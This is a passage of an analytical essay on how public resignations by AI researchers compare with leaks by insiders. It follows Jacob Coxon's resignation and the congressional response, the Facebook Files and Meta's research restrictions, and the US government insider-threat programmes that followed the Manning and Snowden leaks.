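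Lichtenberg gave most of the credit to public anger about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one in their own area. Sharma resigned as opinion was turning in February and March, and Coxon resigned after it had hardened. The timing fits Lichtenberg's explanation, but opposing a data centre because of electricity bills is very different from fearing extinction. The anger may have had an indirect effect, by making people more willing to believe the worst of the companies.

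Lichtenberg also suggested that the post became popular partly because it was already popular. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it themselves. A chance event, such as an influential account sharing a post early, can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the post's 150 million views don't show whether Coxon was right.

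Lambert's explanation was similar. He wrote that people had been trying to raise alarm about AI risk for years with little effect, but that by September conditions had changed because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's startling progress in mathematics. *AI 185 preference cascade*, an instalment of a weekly newsletter on AI, describes a related process that began before Coxon's post, in which people who had privately feared AI admitted it once others did. On that view, Coxon greatly amplified a process that was already under way.

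It also helped that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspected that he had also told AI safety groups that morning and asked them to share the post. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gives similar warnings, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company for money, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

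Most of these conditions were outside Coxon's control, and Lambert thought that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected the post to spread so widely. Public resignations usually have results much closer to those of Leike's, Sharma's and Hinton's, so Coxon's case alone does not prove that lawful warnings work.

### The response in Congress

Politicians from both parties reacted quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

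The most concrete result appeared to be a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. Its backers were Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relayed that story and said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

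Coxon's post cannot have been the origin of the bill, and at most it helped an effort already under way. Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that on 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon posted, Klobuchar said she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Aides told Roll Call for *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the text also built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

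The push did not last. The senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold at one point, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The company wanted the law to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding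 state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and she voiced her concerns about the talks on 9 September, one day after the resignation. On 11 September, Gold (2026) predicted "a rocky road ahead" in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar had both said that their committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The parties had not reached an agreement after three weeks of intense public attention.

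Lawmakers were also seeking attention for several other bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in the week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Representative Ted Lieu used the resignation to renew his call for a "kill switch" on powerful models.

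*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which removes one of the objections Cantwell had raised in September. By then there had been an election and three more months of AI news, so it is hard to say how much Coxon influenced these proposals.

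Coxon also had powerful opponents. President Trump called the fears a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. At the end of September the White House settled on its voluntary accord, which six companies signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). Both statements fit the administration's existing opposition to regulating AI, which Coxon's warning does not seem to have strengthened or weakened.

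### A hearing in New York and talk of a slowdown

The clearest scrutiny that can be traced to Coxon came from New York City's council. He testified on 5 October at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and the council subpoenaed the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

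Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none of the four could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Menin called this answer "flippant at best".

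The hearing put company representatives on the record under some pressure, which few earlier warnings had achieved. But Coxon's testimony consisted of a forecast and a description of a "move fast, break things" culture, and it gave the council no new fact to pursue. Senator Hawley could be more specific in his inquiry into OpenAI because he had a series of events to ask about. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and the company's response, and called OpenAI's reported failure to put safeguards in place after discovering the attack "reckless".

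One bill before the council would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any resulting fines. This would make protected disclosures more attractive relative to leaks. It would not have helped Coxon, who had not reported a violation.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Musk responded within days, all saying they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Altman also promised outside evaluators much closer access to OpenAI. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a four-part strategy that included lobbying Congress for mandatory safety rules and supporting global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Companies rarely draft such strategies overnight, so OpenAI had probably been preparing it since the summer's incidents. The resignation may have affected the timing of these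 statements more than their content.

None of them amounted to a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same period, and the Center for AI Safety covered the release and Coxon's resignation in the same newsletter on 15 September. Anthropic did postpone a training run, but Amodei did not announce the postponement until the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that no incident had prompted it.

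### The attempt to discredit him

Some people questioned Coxon's motives almost as soon as his post spread. Parker Thayer, a researcher, called it the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid over a long time, and that Coxon's post had set it off. A psy op, or psychological operation, is an organised attempt to manipulate what people believe. By 15 September, the conservative site PJ Media had published *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026), which listed "AI doomerism" among its examples.

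Thayer's evidence, according to Ough, was that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI had shared the thread in its first minutes, when sharing matters most to the platform's algorithm, and that these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the post came so close in time to Sanders's bill.

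The pattern of early sharing is real, and Lambert accepted that some coordination had probably taken place. He called it "opportunistic media coordination", normal practice for anyone with an announcement to make, and thought that most politicians had joined in once the issue was gaining attention. Shared donors show that the people involved have connections to one another, but not that anyone paid Coxon or told him what to write. Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested in Anthropic to help steer a more careful company.

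A second accusation was that Coxon's warning served the industry. Critics held that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, and want regulation because small competitors could not afford to comply. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, answered that they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Coxon's lost shares also fit the theory poorly. OpenAI was urging Congress to pass safety legislation, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic objected to one of the enforcement powers proposed for the Senate bill. A company can want rules that suit it and also employ people who are sincerely afraid, so the industry's interests reveal little about Coxon's motives.

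Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence, instead portrayed Coxon in an essay of 15 September as a committed activist who had entered the industry. Even if that is accurate, it does not weaken the substance of Coxon's warning, since Hubinger and others confirmed what he said about his colleagues' beliefs. The portrayal could still do damage by encouraging companies to ask which other employees arrived with convictions, and recruiters to avoid applicants who seem to have them. Coxon had broken no rule, so these recruiters would be guarding against lawful criticism.

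Lambert complained that people were scapegoating Coxon based on his account's metadata and personal details. He considered Coxon sincere and pointed out that more established researchers had vouched for him. Forlini objected, more fairly, that Coxon frightened the public without saying what anyone should do about it.

It is difficult to tell how much harm this did. The Senate talks stalled over the content of the bill, and Cruz said he still wanted to move forward. Republican senator Thom Tillis publicly disputed Trump's use of the word "hoax". Musk joined the calls for a slowdown within days of describing the warning as a psy op. Measuring the effect on the reputation of AI safety advocates would take a poll that asked about trust in them before and after September. The surveys in Lichtenberg's article concern data centres and electricity bills, and people could change their views on those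 without changing whom they trust about extinction.

### How much worse a leak would have been

Coxon's experience suggests that much of the political effort to discredit insiders who issue warnings has little to do with whether they broke the law. His critics had no offence to point to and built their case from donor lists, timing and early shares. If he had published Anthropic's documents, they would presumably have made most of the same accusations and added a true one, that he had leaked them. Only that added accusation, and any further doubt it created, could fairly be attributed to the leak.

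The addition might still be large, because a proven breach of confidence is easier to explain on television than a theory about overlapping foundations. A breach would also have made it harder for Hubinger, Marks and Benton to agree with Coxon, since doing so could have looked like approving of it. If they hadn't supported him, the companies could have dismissed him as a junior employee with four months' service.

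There is no public sign that Anthropic restricted its safety staff's access to information or monitored them more closely because Coxon resigned. Its counterintelligence team had begun growing well before he left. A resignation that leaks nothing gives a security department no vulnerability to fix. If a company tightens access right after a leak, the leak probably explains more of that reaction than a resignation would, after accounting for concerns about spies and competitors.

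A single case is not enough to estimate the size of either effect. Coxon attracted some of his critics because 150 million people might have seen his post, and an obscure technical leak could easily provoke less hostility. The fairest comparison would be between a leak and a resignation that reached similar audiences in the same political climate, but no such pair exists among the AI cases.

The public may not draw the legal distinction. Coxon had disclosed no wrongdoing, but Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, and Ough asked in an article's subtitle whether whistleblowers should be trusted. If readers group all insiders who criticise AI companies together, a later leaker could damage the standing of people who, like Coxon, took care to reveal nothing.

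## The Facebook Files and the company's response

Unlike any AI company, Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) has had a proven leak by safety staff that is old enough to judge by its results. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on reducing election misinformation, released tens of thousands of pages of internal documents because she thought the company was hiding how much harm it did. Much of the material was research by colleagues who studied how Facebook's products hurt people, and whose jobs therefore resembled those of safety staff at an AI company.

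Haugen copied the documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled investors, according to CBS News, which published the complaints. Congress received redacted copies of the documents, which CBS News and 16 other American news organisations later reviewed. The Wall Street Journal had the documents earlier and began publishing a series called the Facebook Files in mid-September. Its best-known article described studies in which some teenage girls said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that, for most of the problems its studies covered, girls who were struggling said Instagram helped more often than they said it made things worse.

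US law protected only some of these disclosures. It shields an employee who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives similar protection to employees of public companies who take evidence of shareholder fraud to a member of Congress. But in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about Boeing employees that the act does not protect disclosures to the media, so Haugen's disclosure to the Journal was a leak. According to AIWI, Haugen first consulted a lawyer, who helped her obtain whistleblower protection through the SEC. To qualify, her complaints had to argue that Facebook had deceived investors, although her main worry was about users.

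### Five years of scrutiny

On 27 September 2021, about two weeks after the Journal's article on teenage girls, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, the fastest result of the leak. In May, 44 attorneys general had asked the company to drop the plan, but it had carried on. The leaked documents very probably caused the pause, although the earlier campaign had made the plan easier to abandon.

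They also led directly to several hearings. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had to answer senators' questions that December. Unlike Jacob Coxon five years later, Haugen gave lawmakers specific findings to ask about.

The SEC complaints seem to have achieved the least. Just Security, a law and policy site, suggested in October 2021 that Facebook might have more to fear from the SEC than from Congress, but the SEC is not publicly known to have brought a case based on the complaints. If Haugen had gone only to the SEC, her safest option legally, the public might have learned very little.

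The largest result was a settlement that took nearly five years to reach. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general began investigating Meta in November 2021, and 29 states sued the company in federal court in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children and hiding the harm. A trial began in Oakland in August 2026. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). It also agreed to cap the time that children can spend on its platforms each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and check users' ages more reliably. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

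Meta will pay its $17 billion child safety settlement with states over ten years (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). The average annual payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the product changes may matter more than the money. Ruwitch thought the deal could be a turning point for the many other lawsuits against social media companies.

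Ortutay and Chan wrote that the states' investigation followed newspaper reports, the earliest of them in the Journal. The documents therefore helped cause the investigation, or at least affected its timing, since many of the same officials were already worried about Instagram in May 2021. Haugen should not be credited with the whole settlement, because her documents were only part of the evidence by the time of the trial. The states had used their legal powers to obtain other internal documents, and a former engineering director, Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta put profit before safety. The states also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, a claim that did not depend on Haugen's research documents.

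In a separate case in March 2026, a New Mexico jury awarded the state $375 million after finding that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children. Haugen's documents were mostly background in that case, because the state had run its own undercover investigation, in which investigators used accounts to pose as children.

Congress has done less than the courts. In February 2022, after the hearings, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care towards minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 (statement from Blackburn's office, carried by Capitol Releases), but the House did not vote on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117, without the duty of care (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee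 unanimously approved the Senate's bill on 5 August, which left the two chambers to settle their differences (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The documents helped bring about the bill, but they are only background to the current dispute over what it should require.

### Tighter control over research

In October 2021 Facebook told employees that it would limit who could read some internal discussion groups, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. The groups dealt with subjects such as platform security and protecting elections. The company argued that leaks made teams less effective and could put employees who worked on sensitive subjects at risk. It also said it had been planning the change for months, according to IT World Canada's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks*.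 If so, Haugen's disclosures may have hastened the restriction but did not originally cause it.

The new controls on research are easier to connect to Haugen. Nieman Lab's *After a flood of leaks, the company formerly known as Facebook* (2021) quotes a November 2021 report in The Verge that the documents had not yet led to meaningful changes in Meta's products but had left "a lasting mark" on its research and integrity divisions. Integrity is the company's word for work on harmful content and behaviour. According to a copy of the Verge article, *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), ten of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research summit had to pass a second, stricter review to reduce the risk of leaks. Senior leaders also slowed the internal release of integrity research, and some researchers had to distinguish what their data supported from their own opinions.

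Google had reacted similarly a few years earlier. In 2018 employees' leaks helped reporters reveal Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine planned for China. Google let the Maven contract lapse and later said it had ended Dragonfly, though open protests by thousands of employees also contributed. The Intercept reported that managers cut off employees' access to documents about Dragonfly soon after it revealed the project. In 2019 Google tightened its rules on employees opening documents unrelated to their work, and that November it dismissed four employees, accusing some of them of searching for and sharing such material. The four said they were really dismissed for trying to organise colleagues. Google, once known for letting its engineers read almost anything, became more closed even though the leakers had largely got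 what they wanted. As with OpenAI's later access restrictions, it is hard to say how much of the tightening came from leaks alone.

The fullest account of what happened to Meta's research came in 2025, when six current and former researchers made disclosures to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represented them. Two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, said the company responded to Haugen's disclosures with rules to "manipulate, control, and erase data". According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. He said that when he found that many women suffered harassment in virtual reality, Meta removed questions about psychological harm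 from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know.

Cayce Savage, who led research on children's safety in virtual reality, similarly said in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that researchers across the company faced sudden censorship after Haugen's disclosures. They heard that it was for their own protection, to keep them out of future "leaks". According to a U.S. Senate document citing the whistleblowers' exhibits, researchers also could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Body image was the subject of the Instagram research that had caused Facebook the most trouble in 2021.

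Meta called the claims "nonsense" built on selectively leaked documents. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, on issues including youth safety and well-being. That figure is good evidence that research continued, but much weaker evidence against what Sattizahn and Savage alleged, because a company can approve a study after removing its most important question.

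The two sides also disagree about a visit to a family in Germany, described in The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025). Sattizahn said Meta ordered him to erase evidence that children there had received sexual demands in virtual reality. Meta replied that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn called the company's replies to the Post "dishonest, at best" in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). Privacy law could have given Meta a real reason to delete a recording, but it would not explain removing questions from a survey of adults.

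Some of the best evidence comes from four sets of messages between Meta's researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023, that surfaced in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work on teenagers. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* held that Meta could not keep the messages secret under attorney-client privilege, which normally lets clients withhold confidential exchanges with their lawyers. The privilege does not apply when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to think that Meta had done so, but did not decide whether it had.

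Two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents in January 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce* (2026), which supported Meta, the federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The Chamber also recorded that the District's appeals court declined in July to overturn Williams's order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error". The courts were mainly deciding whether the advice amounted to misconduct, but even lawful advice can leave a company knowing less about the harm it does. Meta did not dispute before Williams that the messages were accurate.

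Two of the six researchers who came forward in 2025 may have lost their jobs for it, although they used lawful channels. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) asked Meta about the dismissals of Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who had been anonymous until then. Their lawyers said that Meta had tried to confirm their identities through court proceedings, and that it attributed the dismissals to a reorganisation in which each man was the only person on his team to lose his job. They also accused Meta of a long campaign to discredit whistleblowers as "leakers". This is one side's account of an employment dispute, but if it is right, Meta treated protected disclosures much as it would have treated leaks, and insiders have less reason to choose the lawful route.

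### How a leak can discourage research

A study that finds harm can help a company work out what to fix. Once an insider has leaked such studies, executives know that the next one might also reach a newspaper or a courtroom, where it would be proof that they knew about the problem. A manager deciding whether to commission a study must now weigh what the company would learn against how much the findings could harm it, and can avoid that risk by not commissioning the study.

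The company can also let the study go ahead but have lawyers supervise it. Attorney-client privilege protects their advice about what to ask and how to word the results, but it does not generally protect the findings. Fewer colleagues see the work, so product teams are less likely to act on it. Researchers learn which proposals get rejected and stop making them, so the next insider has less to reveal.

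At the hearing, Savage told senators that she wished she could say what percentage of children suffered abuse in Meta's virtual reality, but that the company had not allowed her to find out. Haugen had been able to show Congress survey results, but Savage could often offer only what she had seen herself and heard from families. The later insiders still revealed messages about the controls, and evidence that a company avoided learning about a danger can be almost as damaging as evidence that it knew.

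The timing suggests the leak explains only part of the change. The extra reviews in autumn 2021 came before the wave of lawsuits, and fear of further leaks best explains them. But Savage said legal scrutiny became much more severe during her time on the virtual reality team, so that by 2023 she could not have published her own reports from early 2022. By October 2022 a federal court was handling a large group of lawsuits against Meta over teenagers' mental health, and all four sets of messages in the District's case date from after that. A company facing lawsuits has reason to control its research even if no employee leaks again, because the other side can demand its documents. If a protected disclosure had led to the same lawsuits, it would probably have had much the same effect on research.

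The good and bad effects of Haugen's disclosures are therefore hard to separate, because the investigations that led to the settlement also made research riskier for Meta. A law that required companies to study certain harms and share the results with a regulator would weaken this link, since avoiding the research would no longer be the safer choice.

One reply is that research that management ignores protects nobody, so losing it does little harm. Sattizahn's account of his work before the leak supports this. His studies of Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods, found fraud, harassment and threats, but he said that product teams rejected even simple safety measures, such as stopping people from messaging strangers with a single click, because these might reduce use of the product. On another team, he said, managers turned down his safety proposals and concentrated on features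 such as a prayer-hands emoji. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, describes a common pattern in which executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, employees speak out, and the company then dissolves the team. If safety teams are already in decline before employees speak out, some of the research would have disappeared without a leak.

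Outside pressure also led to changes that internal research had not. Savage said that Instagram made educating parents a priority only after Haugen's disclosures, although research had long shown that it was needed. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees in 2025 that leaks make the company less likely to change, according to a report quoted in Grassley's letter. But he had an obvious reason to discourage leaks, and the pause of Instagram for children is a clear counterexample.

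Managers and courts sometimes use a study years after its authors have given up on it, so the reply is persuasive only about research that would have stayed ignored. The studies Haugen released had changed little inside Facebook until she made them public. If Meta's researchers stopped measuring a harm in 2022, no one can later recover what they would have found that year. The loss could be greater at an AI company. University researchers can survey teenagers about Instagram without Meta's permission, but they cannot test an AI model that only its developer can access.

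## The Manning and Snowden leaks and government insider-threat programmes

Most of what is known about Meta's controls comes from testimony and court papers. The US government responded to two much larger leaks with written rules, most of which are now public. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave journalists a large collection of documents about its surveillance. Both said the public had a right to know what the government was doing.

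Manning's leak led to many new controls but almost no reform, while Snowden's led to substantial amounts of both. On 2 June 2015 President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The same day, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report urging the Pentagon to strengthen its insider-threat programmes. The Benton Institute's *Watchdog Says Pentagon Needs to Crank Up ‘Insider Threat’ Monitoring* noted the irony that Congress was limiting surveillance of the public just as Pentagon staff could expect more of it.

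### The rules that followed Manning

The public learned a lot from Manning's documents. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies civilian deaths, estimated that the Iraq files revealed about 15,000 that earlier counts had missed. But Congress passed no reform comparable to the USA FREEDOM Act. A court martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, and Obama commuted most of the sentence in 2017.

The government quickly tightened controls after Manning's leak. The State Department disconnected its database of cables from the military's secret network in November 2010, and Obama signed Executive Order 13587 the following October. Dark Reading's *Executive order is designed to secure information sharing* relayed press reports that the order was meant to prevent another WikiLeaks. According to GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015), a Pentagon team had already made 59 recommendations about insider threats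 in April 2000. After 2010, Congress cited the damage from the leak when it required the Pentagon to set up a programme. Manning's leak therefore seems to have led Congress to make decade-old advice a legal requirement.

*Executive Order 13587* (2011) required every agency that used classified networks to appoint a senior official, set up an insider-threat programme and assess its own compliance each year. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write binding minimum standards for the whole executive branch. The order forbade these bodies to deter or detect disclosures protected by whistleblower laws.

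Obama issued the standards on 21 November 2012 as part of the *National Insider Threat Policy*. Agencies had 180 days to set up programmes that could monitor what people did on all classified networks and detect unusual behaviour. Everyone with a security clearance had to sign an agreement accepting that their activity on any agency network, classified or not, could be used against them. They also had to take training on how to recognise and report a suspicious colleague, within 30 days of starting work and every year after that.

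Agencies also had to give programme staff access to personnel and disciplinary files, payroll records, polygraph reports, travel records, reports of foreign contacts and financial disclosures. Analysts combined these records with data from network monitoring to decide whether someone needed investigating.

The policy defined an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorised access would harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". It listed unauthorised disclosure alongside espionage and terrorism as examples of damage, so an employee who gave a newspaper evidence of misconduct fell into the same category as a spy. Agencies had to tell staff about safeguards against retaliation, but staff who had just signed the monitoring agreement might not have found them very reassuring. According to beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*, the government published the policy only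 after someone outside government had independently obtained it.

### Coverage, cost and false alarms

Putting the rules into practice took much longer than 180 days. GAO found that all six of the Pentagon components it examined had begun to apply the minimum standards by January 2015. But the Pentagon had not done the continuing gap analysis that Congress had required in 2011, and it had no office dedicated to overseeing the work.

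The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Assessment of the Military Services Insider Threat Programs* (2015) found that none of the four military services fully met the standard for monitoring users. The inspector general blamed a lack of guidance and consistent funding from the Pentagon. Almost four years after the executive order, the Air Force had not met the standard on its secret-level network. In a 2021 revision of the minimum standards, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) still listed monitoring "at least one classified network" as a step towards monitoring all of them (ODNI, 2021).

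The total cost is hard to establish, partly because agencies paid for much of the work from other budgets. Dark Reading's *White House Issues Insider Threat Policy* mentioned an early $3.5 million Pentagon contract for software to identify insider threats automatically. The government's overall spending on protecting classified information rose from about $11.6 billion in 2013 to more than $18 billion in 2017, according to the office that oversees classification. Most of that money went on general computer security, which agencies would have needed anyway because of foreign hackers.

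Even less is public about false alarms, but simple arithmetic suggests they are a serious problem. About five million people held security clearances in 2013. If 100 of them were planning a leak, a monitoring system that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 50,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 500 of the people flagged would be planning a leak. Real systems can narrow the list by combining several signs, but they need a baseline of normal behaviour, which only three of GAO's six organisations had established.

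In the summer of 2013, experts told reporters at the McClatchy newspapers that no one had shown that behavioural profiles could predict who would leak. The reporters also found that the government's insider-threat programme extended to agencies with little connection to national security, including the Peace Corps and the Department of Education. A false alarm could damage an employee's career even at these agencies, which had few secrets to protect.

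### Why the first controls did not stop Snowden

Counted from the date of the policy, the 180-day deadline for agencies to have working programmes fell on 20 May 2013, the day Snowden flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong, where he met the journalists. He had already taken the documents by then, so his leak is weak evidence that the controls fail once they are in place and better evidence that they are slow to build. The NSA lost a large number of its own secrets twenty months after Executive Order 13587 made its director jointly responsible, with the secretary of defense, for technical standards to protect classified networks across the government.

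The NSA responded with a second round of controls. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule, already used for nuclear weapons, that barred system administrators from doing certain sensitive work alone. In August he said the agency would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. He added that the NSA had started automating before the leak and that the leak had sped up the process.

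A 2016 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, later obtained by The New York Times, found that the NSA had not fully put the two-person controls into effect. The agency also could not document how many people originally had special access, so no one could check its claims to have reduced the number.

Later leaks are a better test of the controls, and the results are mixed. In 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking tools. SecurityWeek reported that prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former NSA and CIA employee, with the theft in 2018. An internal CIA review found that the stolen files had been on a system without user monitoring, and that the agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it. By contrast, the FBI arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who leaked a report on Russian election interference, two days before The Intercept published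 it. Internal records of who had accessed the report helped identify her.

In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, shared secret documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had noticed his suspicious behaviour and that some had deliberately not reported it. Monitoring seems better at identifying leakers afterwards than at preventing leaks, and its success depends on whether it covers the right system and whether people act on what they see. Any judgment of these programmes is tentative because there is no record of the leaks they deter.

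None of these failures led the government to relax its controls. The White House issued another memorandum in 2014, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). C4ISRNET (2017) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general wanted more progress and pointed to the cases of two contractors. The task force published a framework in November 2018 to take agencies beyond the minimum standards. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.16* (2024) still builds on the 2012 policy. Officials treated each new leak as a reason to extend the controls, so this kind of backlash can last for years without much proof that the controls work.

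### The surveillance that ended and the surveillance that continued

Snowden's first major revelation was that the NSA had been collecting the phone records of most Americans in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government justified this with a secret court's reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

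The USA FREEDOM Act ended this programme in November 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those connected to a specific target, including the target's contacts and their contacts. The agency abandoned this narrower system in 2019 and deleted the records, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), and the legal authority expired in March 2020. Officials cited the system's cost, its limited intelligence value and problems with the data, so Snowden deserves less credit for ending it than for the 2015 law.

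The government still makes targeted requests for business records. The broader Patriot Act rules still apply to investigations and offences that began before 15 March 2020. The government obtained three such orders in 2025, each against one target, but the records included 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers. Despite the ban on bulk collection, the government can still gather information about many people who are not targets.

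The NSA also kept a much more valuable programme that Snowden had exposed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a court order for each target. The government put the number of targets at 89,138 for 2013, the year of the leak. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* reported 129,080 for 2017. By 2025 the number had reached 349,823, nearly four times the 2013 figure.

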